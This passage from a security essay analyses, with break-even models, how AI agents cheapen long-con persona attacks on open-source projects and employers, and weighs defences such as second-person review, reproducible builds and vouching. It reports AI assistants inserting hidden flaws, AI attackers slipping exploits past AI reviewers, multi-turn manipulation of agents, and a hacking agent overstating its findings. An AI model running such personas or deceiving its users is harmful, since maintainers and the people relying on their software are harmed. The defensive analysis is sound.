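Suppose a campaign lasts T months and costs c a month. Each month there is a chance h that somebody exposes it, so it survives to the end with probability (1 − h)^T. If it survives, the betrayal works with probability p and brings in a gain V. On average, the campaign pays when

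p(1 − h)^T V > cT

The inputs in this example are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. A two-year campaign (T = 24) has a 5% chance of exposure each month and, if it survives, a 2% chance that the betrayal works. The chance of surviving is 0.95^24, or about 29%, so the overall chance of success is about 0.6%. At $5,000 a month, roughly the price of a part-time programmer, the campaign costs $120,000 and the gain must exceed about $20.5 million to justify it. Using an agent with a little supervision, at $200 a month, lowers the cost to $4,800 and the required gain to about $0.82 million.

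This calculation assumes the attacker pays for all 24 months even if someone exposes the persona in the third. If spending stops at exposure, the average campaign lasts about 14 months, and the required gain falls to about $12.1 million for the expensive campaign and $0.48 million for the cheap one, which is still a twenty-fifth as much.

The chance of exposure has a less obvious effect:

| Chance of exposure each month | Chance of lasting 24 months | Gain needed at $5,000 a month | Gain needed at $200 a month |
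|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | $7.6 million | $0.31 million |
| 5% | 29% | $20.5 million | $0.82 million |
| 10% | 8% | $75 million | $3.0 million |
| 17% | 1% | $525 million | $21 million |

Doubling the monthly cost doubles the gain an attacker needs, but doubling the chance of exposure from 5% to 10% multiplies that gain by 3.7. Defenders could therefore offset a 25-fold fall in the cost of labour by raising the chance of exposure from 5% to about 17%, for instance by having a second person read every change.

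Raising the monthly risk works because the risk compounds, so it is much less effective against short campaigns. Over three months, raising it from 5% to 10% increases the required gain by only 18%, less than doubling the attacker's costs would. The two measures have about the same effect on a 13-month campaign.

### Why anyone would wait

Waiting makes sense only if it raises p, the chance that the betrayal works, or increases the gain. Otherwise, the shortest campaign is best. At a risk of 5% a month, a second year cuts the campaign's chance of survival from 54% to 29%. If the gain stays the same, p has to rise by at least 85%, say from 1% to 1.85%, to make up for the added risk. This would be true even if the agent worked for free, so cheap labour gives attackers a good reason to run more campaigns, but not necessarily longer ones.

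Economists have studied the same choice in a more general form. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considered someone who must decide whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or by "performing useful services", and at some point they may benefit from exploiting that credibility. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) explains that in Sobel's model and a later version of it, a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. In Morris's own two-period game, the bad adviser has no more reason to protect their reputation in the last period, so they push for the decision they want.

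Good service is evidence of honesty only if dishonest people provide less of it. Agents could help impostors keep it up for years with little effort, because agents don't get bored, change jobs or have children as honest volunteers do. Suppose one newcomer in 1,000 is an impostor, and 5% of honest newcomers are still contributing after two years. If the work takes so much effort that only 0.5% of impostors last that long, about one in 10,000 of the remaining contributors is an impostor. If agents let half of the impostors last, it is about one in 100. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a long record could go from reassuring to slightly suspicious.

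### Waiting for a bigger prize

An attacker who already has access must still decide when to use it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this decision for any "resource" that lets someone into a target's computers, including an insider or social engineering. The paper compares the decision to choosing when to use a double agent. Waiting for an important event may be worthwhile, but the enemy may discover the agent first.

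Two probabilities describe the resource. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it alone, and Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work if the attacker uses it. The stakes change from year to year, like the roll of a die, and the attacker chooses the lowest roll worth acting on. The value R of the resource is then

R = q(G + wSR) + (1 − q)wPR

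where q is the chance that this year's stakes are high enough, G is the average gain when they are, and w discounts next year's gains (0.9 in their example). Solving for R gives

R = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

and the best threshold is whichever one makes R largest.

A persona with a 5% monthly risk of exposure has a Persistence of about 0.54 over a year. If betrayal always destroys the persona (S = 0) and the possible stakes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the attacker should act on any stake of 2 or more. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should wait for at least an 8, or at least a 16 if the monthly risk is only 1%.

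Patience is worthwhile mainly when a few opportunities are far better than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that when the stakes hardly change, as for a criminal with stolen credit card details, the best policy is to start immediately and continue for as long as possible.

The formula also assigns no cost to waiting. That was inaccurate for a persona run by a programmer, who has to be paid even in months when nothing happens, but it is nearly accurate for an agent. An attacker using an agent could keep a trusted persona in place and decide later what to use it for.

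The break-even calculation counts the gain only once, so it omits the value of staying hidden after the betrayal. If access has a 90% chance of surviving each use, the attacker can expect to use it ten times. The $200-a-month campaign would then need a gain of only about $82,000 per use, ignoring the cost of maintaining access. Staying hidden benefits a spy who reads a company's email far more than a thief who empties a wallet, because the wallet's owner will notice the theft. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, avoided detection for 17 months. It sped up some centrifuges in short, damaging bursts, rather than destroying them outright, and hid the changes from the control panel.

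### Shared failures and scarce documents

For $120,000, an attacker could run one persona for two years with a human operator, or 25 with AI agents. If the 25 campaigns were independent, the chance of at least one success would rise from 0.6% to about 14%.

The 25 personas probably wouldn't be independent. One operator's personas may share a language model, a server, a payment method and a few favourite phrases. If exposing any one of them exposed the rest, all 25 would almost certainly be gone long before the two years were up. Even if only one exposure in ten led investigators to the others, the other 24 would initially add about 11% a month to each persona's risk. Combined with its own 5%, that is nearly 16%, close to the level at which the cost advantage disappears. The extra risk would shrink as personas dropped out, but an attacker might still do better with three carefully separated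 personas than with 25 poorly separated ones.

The company that supplies the model is one such shared weakness. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude Code came to light only because the hackers had chosen a proprietary model, whose maker could see their activity and cut them off. The maker of an open-weight model would not have seen it. The campaign was also easy to notice because it made thousands of requests at its peak, often several a second. A persona that writes one polite email every few days would be much harder for a supplier to spot.

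The formula also leaves out the cost of accounts and documents. Suppose a believable account history, or a false employee's papers and bank account, costs $10,000 per persona. The gain needed for the expensive campaign then rises by 8%, while for the cheap one it roughly triples, to $2.5 million. As labour gets cheaper, anything an attacker must obtain separately for each persona makes up a larger share of the total cost.

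### Newcomers who pay their dues

Online communities have always had to deal with people who misbehave and come back under another name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem with a repeated game in which random pairs of players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point, and if both cheat, neither gets any. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets two points, and the partner loses one.

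When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because the other players can punish a known cheat in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can collect two points and return as an apparent newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose a system of dues, in which established players cheat newcomers some of the time and the newcomers cooperate anyway until they are established too. A player then loses more than it gains by starting again under a new name.

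Honest newcomers bear the dues too, and players lose an average of about half a point each over a long stay. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players make occasional mistakes, or a few of them are malicious, no other stable arrangement does much better. Distrusting strangers is therefore a reasonable response when anyone can freely take a new name.

Unpaid patches work like an entry fee for an open-source project. The project benefits from them, but they deter an attacker only if they are hard for the attacker to produce. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones, so any entry fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating keeps the poor out. An operator with agents is like the rich player, because the operator can produce 500 patches with little effort, while an honest volunteer would give up hundreds of evenings to do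 the same. A project that demanded five years of patches instead of two would lose most of its volunteers before it deterred such an operator.

The game also limits a cheat to one extra point per round, so modest dues are enough. Jia Tan could have compromised a huge number of computers at once, and no reasonable amount of spell-checking required as dues would have outweighed that. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) considers a seller who can change names. The seller will stay honest if setting up a new name costs more than e/δ, where e is the effort saved by selling a bad product and δ is the weight the seller gives to the future. Making work easier lowers e, which weakens the temptation to do shoddy work but not the temptation to steal, because the temptation to steal depends on what there is to take.

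Friedman and Resnick also propose certificates that give each person only one name per community without revealing who they are. Cheap labour wouldn't help an attacker get a second certificate, so sockpuppets would be scarce. But the certificates wouldn't stop a patient attacker from earning trust under a single name and betraying it once.

### Many names, one owner

Some computer networks protect themselves by giving the same job to several machines, which works only if the machines belong to different people. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that without a trusted authority to check identities, one party can always pass itself off as several, except under unrealistic conditions.

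The proofs are simple, and three of them apply quite directly to personas:

- A network can demand work from each member as proof that it is a separate machine. Someone with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can then pass as ten members.
- If the network tests its members at different times, the number has no limit, because the attacker can finish one test and reuse the same machine for the next.
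- If existing members can vouch for new ones, an attacker who gets enough false members accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like.

Open-source projects test people in the way that Douceur warns about. Contributors send in patches whenever they like, so one programmer could always pose as several people by working under different names at different times. In practice, the programmer had limited time and had to give each persona its own memory and manner, which restricted how many they could maintain. Agents raise that limit a lot. They also make vouching less reliable, since two patiently built personas could recommend a third, and each would have a real record of work.

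Unlike Douceur's computers, which interact only through messages, a maintainer can phone a contributor, or meet them at a conference and remember their face. That makes extra personas much harder to run, though the false trading firm at Drift passed this kind of check by sending real people.

### Targets that used to be too much trouble

Attackers waste effort on people who will never give them anything. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) treats these people as false positives. If an attack costs C and a success brings a net gain of G, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of viable targets is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

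This explains the absurd emails in the title. Sending them costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, so the scammer wants sceptical people to drop out at the start, and a ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on how often different emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers may instead be copying an old format because they can't afford anything better.

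If a successful campaign nets $1 million and each campaign costs $120,000, attacking every available target is profitable only if more than 10.7% of them are viable. If each campaign costs $4,800, the threshold is 0.48%.

Cheaper attacks also reach more of the viable targets. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can rank a good target above a bad one 90% of the time. If attacks are so expensive that even the most promising 1% of people aren't worth pursuing as a group, the attacker profits most by pursuing only about 5% of the good targets. If attacking everyone would just about break even, the figure rises to 82%. Most of the added targets previously looked unpromising, such as small charities and little-known software packages, and were protected only because attacking them wasn't worth the effort.

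Herley sees "little point in restraint" when effort is free, as with spam. A slow campaign won't be quite free as long as accounts are scarce and a person makes the important decisions. Agents can also start by contacting everyone and drop those who don't respond, as scam compounds already do, so they may waste a week of messages on a bad target instead of two years.

### Whether attackers will prefer speed

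Attackers can use the labor AI saves them to run many fast attacks as easily as a few slow ones. Uren (2025) argues in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* that AI mainly helps attackers who care more about volume than staying hidden, such as ransomware gangs and China's and North Korea's hackers. The evidence is the same Claude Code campaign. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence estimated that one person using the system could do the work of about ten. But Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

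An attacker with thirty targets can tolerate such mistakes. Uren thinks "one meticulous operation is a safer bet" for an attacker who wants a specific, well-guarded target, and expects Western intelligence agencies to keep working slowly, with AI as an assistant.

Uren is writing about breaking into computers, but the point about mistakes also applies to personas. If an agent's blunders raised the monthly chance of exposure from 5% to more than 17%, the $5,000 human in the example above would be the better choice, despite costing 25 times as much. Nobody knows the real figure for agents, but it may be much lower for a persona than for a hacking tool, because a blunder in a friendly chat is easier to excuse than a failed login.

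The ability to make many quick attempts is a stronger argument for speed. Suppose an attacker spends a month on each of 24 equally valuable targets, with the same 5% risk of exposure, and the betrayal works only one time in 1,000. The chance of at least one success is about 2.3%, four times that of the single two-year campaign. Patience is better only if quick attempts almost never work, or if the attacker really wants one particular target and a failed attempt would put it on guard. Even against a very rich target, a quick deception can work. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 needed at most a month to deceive the engineer whose computer they used, although their whole campaign took five months.

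The Claude Code campaign fits this view. According to Just Security, the hackers relied on fairly simple, freely available tools, and only a handful of their intrusions succeeded. The pace was new, and no human team could have matched it. But one campaign is weak evidence of what attackers in general prefer, and a supplier is more likely to notice a fast campaign than a slow one.

A human team has to choose between fast and slow attacks because its members can't do both at once. An operator with agents can run fast attacks for income while a few personas quietly fix bugs at $200 a month each. The fast attacks would show up in the statistics years earlier, since a two-year campaign that began in the autumn of 2026 wouldn't reach its betrayal until the autumn of 2028.

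## Limiting what one trusted person can do

Some slow campaigns will probably earn trust, because the attacker's record will look the same as an honest volunteer's. A project or employer can prepare by assuming that one of its trusted people is an attacker, without having to work out which one, and limiting what anyone can do alone.

The table shows six defences of this kind and how each would probably have affected the XZ Utils backdoor.

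| Defence | Step it blocks | Effect on the XZ backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves every change | Gain access | Might have stopped it, if Collin had questioned the test files |
| Anyone can rebuild the program and compare | Betray and conceal | Would have exposed it only if the rebuild started from the public code |
| A signed record shows how a release was made | Betray and conceal | Would have pushed the trigger into the public code |
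| Programs depend on fewer outside components | Choose a target | Would have closed the route to sshd, but not other routes |
| Permissions are narrow and expire | Gain access | Would have helped only if Collin had kept control of releases |
| Users wait before adopting a release | Betray and conceal | Would have needed a wait of more than a month |

### Approval by a second person

A project can require a second person to approve every change before it is merged. Lins and colleagues note that GitHub can enforce this rule and require several approvals. No one can then commit changes alone, so a persona gains much less from a promotion.

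Tan didn't use a pull request to add the files that hid the backdoor. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by the Debian developer Kekalainen, points out that Tan added test files but no test that used them. Kekalainen thinks only another XZ developer could have recognised this as more than ordinary sloppiness, and in practice that meant Collin. A rule requiring approval would have given Collin a reason to look at the files. But Tan could have added a harmless test to go with them, and Collin had been accepting Tan's work for two years.

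The rule also fails if the second person is a sockpuppet. If the same people ran the Tan and Hans Jansen accounts, they would have technically satisfied a two-person rule when Tan merged Jansen's patches. A project can make this harder by counting only approvals from established maintainers, so the attacker must get two personas promoted. In the earlier break-even example, one persona had a 29% chance of lasting two years. If the risks to each persona are independent, the chance that both last is about 8.5%. Running a second persona also doubles the costs, so the gain needed to justify the $200-a-month campaign rises from $0.82 million to about $5.6 million.

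A genuine second person may approve a change without really reading it. For instance, Google's staff quickly approved Tan's request to switch off part of the OSS-Fuzz testing. The risk grows as a campaign goes on, because people tend to read a colleague's code less carefully than a stranger's. Reading everyone's changes equally carefully would help, but overloaded maintainers don't have the time. A project with one maintainer has no second person to approve changes.

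### Whether people notice deliberate flaws

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran the best-known test of human reviewers, and one of the most criticised, by using false names to send a few deliberately flawed patches to Linux kernel developers. The developers later learned of the study and, in April 2021, banned the university from contributing. They also rechecked hundreds of its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

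The researchers presented the experiment as evidence that flawed patches could get through. After its own review, the kernel community concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the flawed ones. Either way, a few patches from unknown accounts reveal little about how the same maintainers would treat someone who had already contributed 500 good ones. The reaction also made the experiment much harder to repeat on unsuspecting volunteers.

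*Beware EviLLM* (2026) tested something closer to misplaced trust. Participants did a programming task with an AI assistant that secretly inserted two kinds of security flaw into its code. In one version of the attack, seven of eight participants submitted code with both flaws, and in another, 10 of 13 missed both. One participant noticed that the assistant's web address looked insecure but submitted the flawed code anyway. More experienced programmers did only slightly better, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. A careful maintainer should do better than the participants, who were trying to finish a task and not reviewing somebody else's work, but a tired maintainer rushing through a backlog may not.

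### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read every line of every change without getting tired, but until recently they weren't much use. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested GitHub's AI reviewer on seven collections of code with hundreds of known security flaws. The reviewer made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style.

A year later, newer reviewers did far better on a different test. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had six AI attackers hide exploitable flaws in real maintenance work on 14 widely used software libraries, including XZ. Three AI reviewers then examined and repaired the code, and the researchers ran each attacker's exploit on the resulting code. The reviewers stopped between 85% and 91% of 1,088 working attacks.

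How well they did depended heavily on where the attackers hid the flaw:

| Where the attacker hid the flaw | Survived Claude Sonnet 5 | Survived Claude Opus 4.8 | Survived GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change, written from a description of the task | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One change, written with the project's real fix to imitate | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| A history of 50 to 199 real changes | 24% | 17% | 19% |

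The last row is the closest to a slow campaign, because the attacker works inside a long record of honest maintenance. Yang and colleagues also showed Sonnet 5 the same 143 attacks with and without most of the surrounding history. It caught 90% without the extra history and 80% with it, so the honest work made the attacks somewhat harder to detect.

About one in six attempts of this kind, counting failures and refusals, ended with a working exploit after review. A persona can try more than once, and ten attempts would give the attacker an 84% chance of getting at least one through if each had the same chance and maintainers dismissed every flaw they caught as an honest mistake. Ten attempts in two years is a slow pace. Maintainers would probably become suspicious before the tenth dangerous mistake, but only if somebody kept track of who had made the earlier ones.

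Using reviewers from different companies helps. Yang and colleagues found that a second company's reviewer caught about two-thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed. Different reviewers still tend to miss the same attacks, though. If the three reviewers' misses had been unrelated within each row of the table, about four attacks would have got past all of them, but 28 did.

The attackers weren't using the most restricted models. The most successful model against Sonnet 5 was GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that almost never refused the task. The test covered only flaws in how programs handle memory, and the reviewers worked without human help, so the rates may differ for other flaws or in projects where people also read the code.

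Even if it is no more skilled than Collin, an AI reviewer has an advantage over him because it owes the contributor no gratitude and has no record of two years of friendly emails unless somebody supplies them. But an attacker can practise against a copy of the reviewer as often as they like, which nobody could do with Collin.

Attackers can also manipulate AI systems over a long exchange. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 644 cases in which an attacker tried to steer an agent towards a harmful action. The attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time against the most resistant model, Claude 4.5, and 81.5% against the least resistant, Qwen-3. Defences designed for single-message attacks often worked poorly against these longer ones. None of the tested models was reviewing code, and newer models have since replaced them.

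A project could make its AI reviewer start afresh each time. This is sensible but not enough, since *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated rounds of review still helped attackers get flawed code approved.

Another kind of automatic check runs the program instead of reviewing its code. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents a tool that feeds a program unusual input for ten minutes and looks for behaviour that is both new and atypical of that program. The tool flagged backdoored changes in 90% of test runs and backdoored releases in 83%. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on legitimate changes and 4.3% on legitimate releases, rates low enough for a busy project to tolerate.

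The XZ backdoor would have been harder for the tool to find, because it responded only to someone with a secret key. In many projects, a trusted maintainer can also skip automatic checks. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest that the site hosting the code should run them, outside the maintainers' control.

### Checking that a release matches the public code

Even a perfect reviewer of XZ's public code would have missed the trigger, because Tan put it only in the release package. Other defences check the steps that turn the public code into the program users install.

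A build is the process that turns code into a working program. It is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same code gets exactly the same file. Several people can then build the program independently and compare results to agree on whether somebody tampered with the build, according to Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method.

Adoption of reproducible builds has grown quickly in parts of the Linux world. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the testing branch would no longer accept new packages that others could not reproduce, or updates that make an existing package unreproducible. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reports that 98.29% of the packages that are identical for every type of processor already passed. In June 2026, the Reproducible Builds project reported that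 66.7% of the apps in IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, were reproducible.

Package services for individual programming languages started with weaker safeguards. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), developers have typically built packages on their own machines and uploaded the result. Most services controlled neither the build nor the evidence of where a package came from, so users had to trust the uploader.

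Reproducible builds alone would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, because Debian started from Tan's package and anyone who repeated the build would have got the same backdoor. Starting from a package like this was common. In 2024, Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that important server programs rely on and found that only 10 came directly from an automatic copy of the public code.

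Malka (2025) tried a stronger version of the check in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, building XZ once from Tan's package and once from the public code, then comparing the results. The compression library built from Tan's package was about 48 kilobytes larger and contained an extra function from the backdoor.

At first, though, the two builds were identical. Malka was using NixOS, a Linux distribution the attacker hadn't targeted, so the backdoor stayed inactive until Malka imitated the conditions that switched it on. A check like this has to run on the systems the attacker wants to reach.

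Comparing the release package directly with the public code would be simpler, but legitimate packages also differ from that code. Kekalainen's audit shows that XZ 5.8.1, which Collin released after the attack, includes an automatically generated script of 26,434 lines that isn't in the public code. Few people would read the whole script to look for one altered line.

Debian now has tools to do some of this work. In December 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum had launched orig-check, which tries to recreate a project's release package and compares it with the one Debian uses. The following March, he launched Debaudit, which Reproducible Builds describes as checking that Debian's source packages faithfully represent the original projects' code.

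An ordinary signature shows who published a package, but Tan's signatures on the backdoored packages were genuine. A signed release record also identifies the exact public code and the automated process that produced the package. Lins and colleagues propose storing these records in a public log, where anyone can check them and a maintainer can spot a release that somebody else made in their name.

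If XZ had accepted only releases with a record like this, Tan would have had to move the trigger into the public code. Debian's developers disagreed about how much that would have helped. Vincent Bernat argued that Tan would have done so and succeeded anyway. Ted (2024), in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, replied that more people build and test from the public code, so someone might have noticed earlier. Tan had put nearly all of the attack there and kept only the trigger out, presumably because including it seemed too risky. Ted also admitted that very few developers worked on XZ, so there might have been nobody to notice.

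*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a defence that works even if nobody notices the malicious code: separating the stages of a build so that the stage that produces the program can't read test files. This would have kept the backdoor out of the finished library even with Tan's trigger in place. An attacker who knew about the restriction would have had to hide the code among ordinary source files, where reviewers are more likely to look.

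AI can also examine the finished program. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 compared a clean version of the XZ library with the backdoored one and correctly labelled the changes malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini labelled them harmless when it worked from its own summary, but not when it worked from GPT-5's. The models may have recognised the XZ case, which was already famous, so a new backdoor would be a fairer test.

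### Fewer dependencies, narrower permissions and slower updates

The fewer outside components a program loads, the fewer projects an attacker can use to reach it. Once systemd stopped loading XZ's compression library automatically, XZ became a much less attractive target.

A patient attacker can look for another route, and Tan's sabotage of the Landlock check suggests that a second attack was already in preparation. Lins and colleagues also recommend running risky components in a separate, restricted process, as Android does with the software that reads media files. A backdoor in the component could then reach much less of the system, but developers have to design this separation for each program, which takes considerable effort.

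Narrow permissions limit what a fake persona gains from promotion. OpenSourceMalware advises maintainers to give a new colleague only the access they need. If Collin had kept the right to publish releases to himself, Tan would have had to get the backdoor's trigger past him.

Expiring permissions help most when an attacker has stolen someone's access. OpenSourceMalware reports that a long-lived publishing token, which works like a password for uploading releases, was still active on an older branch of Axios when attackers took over Jason Saayman's computer. Short-lived tokens give attackers less to steal, but they don't protect a computer that an attacker already controls. Expiring permissions would hardly have affected Tan, because Collin would have had every reason to renew such an active colleague's access.

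A persona can also get around narrow permissions by gaining them one at a time, as Tan did. A project that reviewed everyone's combined access once a year would be more likely to notice how much access one person had collected.

Delays give other people time to find a problem in a release before most users install it. One of the malicious packages in the Axios attack was only 18 hours old, and OpenSourceMalware notes that a 24-hour waiting period would have blocked automatic downloads of it.

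Debian's usual wait of about a week between its unstable and testing branches was too short to catch the XZ backdoor, which Freund disclosed 34 days after the first bad release. He found it only because he was running the new version, so a delay helps little unless some people use new releases early or automatic checks examine them. Someone who has already spent two years on a campaign can easily wait another month. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, which gives an attacker a respectable reason to ask for an exception.

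### The same limits at work

Employers call the two-person rule separation of duties, which means no employee can complete a sensitive task alone. One person might request a payment and another release it. Companies can apply the rule more strictly than volunteer projects because they can pay the second person to review the work carefully.

Requiring several people to approve an action fails if they all rely on the same false information. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve the transfer. The hackers had tampered with the approval software so that it showed the approvers a routine transaction. Approvers need a separate way to check what they are approving, just as a software reviewer needs to see the code that will actually reach users.

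Monitoring has caught several fake employees, usually because of their equipment or an early attempt to do harm. KnowBe4, a security training company, unknowingly hired a North Korean worker in 2024. The company says its security software detected malware on the worker's new laptop soon after it arrived, and staff cut the laptop off within about half an hour. KnowBe4 also gave new employees very limited access, so the worker couldn't have reached much. In one of the Huntress cases, a remote-control device exposed the fake employee.

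These cases provide little evidence about false employees who use ordinary equipment and stay within their permissions. Because their daily work is normal, monitoring is more likely to catch them when they finally copy a large amount of code or open files unrelated to their job. By then it may be too late to prevent the theft, so limiting what each person can access matters more than monitoring.

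Those limits have to cover software as well as people. The Binance hackers, for example, took over two developers' systems with the help of an internal AI tool. If a tool can act on several people's machines, anyone who controls it may be able to get around a rule that requires two of those people to agree.

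## Deciding whom to trust, and protecting the people who decide

A rule that two people must approve every change works only if they really are two people and at least one of them is honest. So somebody still has to decide whom to let in. In a small project, that person is often a tired volunteer who can judge newcomers only by their emails and patches.

### What still costs an impostor something

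Contributing to open source used to take enough effort to put off many people who weren't really interested, and some who were. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how, in the days of mailing lists, contributors had to subscribe, learn the project's habits, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. An agent can now do all of these things.

The same article suggests that someone who has consistently sorted bug reports or improved documentation "has proven they understand your project's voice". But agents are good at this kind of work. In one large collection of pull requests, maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes. An account's age proves even less, since an attacker can open an account and wait. The JiaT75 account was nine months old when Tan first sent XZ a patch.

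*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, a 2026 proposal for open-source projects, argues that a contributor's reputation can't fully replace evidence about a specific change. That is a good rule for reviewing patches, but it doesn't help a maintainer decide whom to promote.

Signals of trustworthiness stay hard for an attacker to obtain when software can't produce them and each persona needs its own. Examples are attending a meeting in person and being recommended by a member who risks their own reputation. These signals don't prove honesty, and requiring any of them keeps out some honest people.

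| Check | What an impostor needs | Honest people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching | One member who trusts the persona | Newcomers who know nobody |
| Meeting in person | Someone willing to travel and be seen | People who live far away or can't afford the trip |
| Documents and a video interview | Stolen or borrowed papers, and often a stand-in | People without suitable papers, or who need to hide their names |
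| Personhood credential | A different person's credential for each persona | People whom no issuer reaches |

### Vouching

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, published Vouch, a system that lets a project accept contributions only from people its members have vouched for. The project keeps a list of names in a text file. A trusted member adds someone by writing a short comment, and software checks each new pull request's author against the list and can close requests from anyone who isn't on it. Members can also "denounce" somebody, which blocks them. Hashimoto, quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026), leaves it to each project to decide who deserves a vouch and why.

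Vouching for contributors has an advantage over banning them. A banned contributor can get around the ban by returning under a new name, which is a long-standing problem, but the new name won't be on the list of vouched people.

Collin would probably have vouched for Tan, because he was pleased with Tan's early patches. Vouch controls only who may submit work, so a project that uses it still has to decide separately who gets commit access.

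Projects can read each other's lists, so that someone trusted in one "can automatically be assumed trustworthy in another project", according to the documentation copied in ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026). This saves honest contributors from having to earn trust again in each project, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose 50 projects share their lists and each has a 1% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular persona. There is about a 39% chance that at least one does so, and all 50 would then trust the persona. If they required vouches from two different projects, the chance would fall to about 9%. The real chance would be higher, because the first vouch makes the second easier to get.

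Counting vouches also fails if one person holds several accounts, as Douceur's proofs imply. For reputation systems used by AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes allowing each person only one basic credential and tying every agent to a person.

A project could make members more careful by suspending the vouching rights of anyone who recommends an impostor. But members would then hesitate to vouch for strangers at all. The documentation calls Vouch experimental and gives no results, so it isn't clear how well it works even against ordinary bad patches.

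### Debian's key signing and meetings in person

Debian has had stronger requirements for new members for decades. Members sign their packages and messages with a cryptographic key, and under Debian's guide for new maintainers, an existing member must have signed an applicant's key. Applicants must also submit patches and work for a while under a developer who uploads their packages.

A key signature attests to the key owner's identity. Debian's keyring instructions tell members to sign a key only after meeting its owner in person and verifying their identity, commonly with a passport or driving licence. A 1999 message on the Debian mailing lists warned that the signer makes no claim about how far to trust the owner. *Key Signing and The Identity Problem* (2005) adds that Debian's other entry checks establish competence. An applicant can pass both kinds of check and still plan to betray the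 project.

Volunteers are also not trained to spot false documents. At Debian's 2006 conference, the developer Martin Krafft presented an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a recognised state, and many people accepted it.

The XZ attacker didn't have to deal with any of this, because Debian checks the people who package software, not the people who write it. Tan never applied to join Debian; an existing member uploaded the backdoored release.

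The Linux kernel project requires developers to have their keys signed by two other kernel developers. According to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, this system has two weaknesses. Anyone can see who has signed whose key, which some developers would rather keep private, and one person maintains the collection of keys by hand, which most projects wouldn't have the resources for. LF Decentralized Trust, which published this account, is a part of the Linux Foundation that promotes a replacement.

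Meetings also exclude people. A version of Debian's instructions kept by Progress Linux says that "geographical and economical challenges" often make key signing impossible. Pseudonymous contributors may have an easier time than they expect. Debian's *Key consistency checks* asks for keys that others can link to a real-world identity, but it also lists an applicant who passed and is identified only by a handle. This suggests that a project can check a contributor's name without publishing it.

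Requiring a trip should deter an attacker because they have to find somebody who will show their face and risk arrest. The people behind the false trading firm that robbed Drift managed this, but an operator with 25 personas would need about 25 such people. The price of the trip does not deter an attacker. The agent-run persona in the break-even example cost $4,800 over two years, so a $2,000 trip would raise the cost by about 40%, which is little compared with a possible gain of millions. The same $2,000 could easily stop a student in a poor country from contributing.

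Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend a lighter version, in which projects periodically review who has commit access and ask whether anyone has met these people at events or seen them in working group meetings. That seems a sensible compromise. A project could keep a maintainer nobody has met but make sure they can't publish a release alone.

### Identity documents and live interviews

North Korean workers have got past employers' document checks and video interviews. Zorz reports that they apply using the real LinkedIn accounts of the people they impersonate, so an employer who looks up the applicant finds a genuine career history.

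*Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper on proving that someone online is real, explains why remote document checks are getting weaker. AI tools can produce a realistic picture of someone holding a fake driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. More expensive checks compare the details with official records, but the American service that the paper describes doesn't compare the face with the photograph on file.

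An interviewer can test whether people understand the work they submitted by asking them questions about it. An agent can easily answer such questions by email, so the interviewer should ask them live and without warning. This still fails if a stand-in repeats answers supplied by somebody else. Employers could make that harder by holding several calls over the year and checking that the same person appears each time. No public study has measured how many impostors this would catch.

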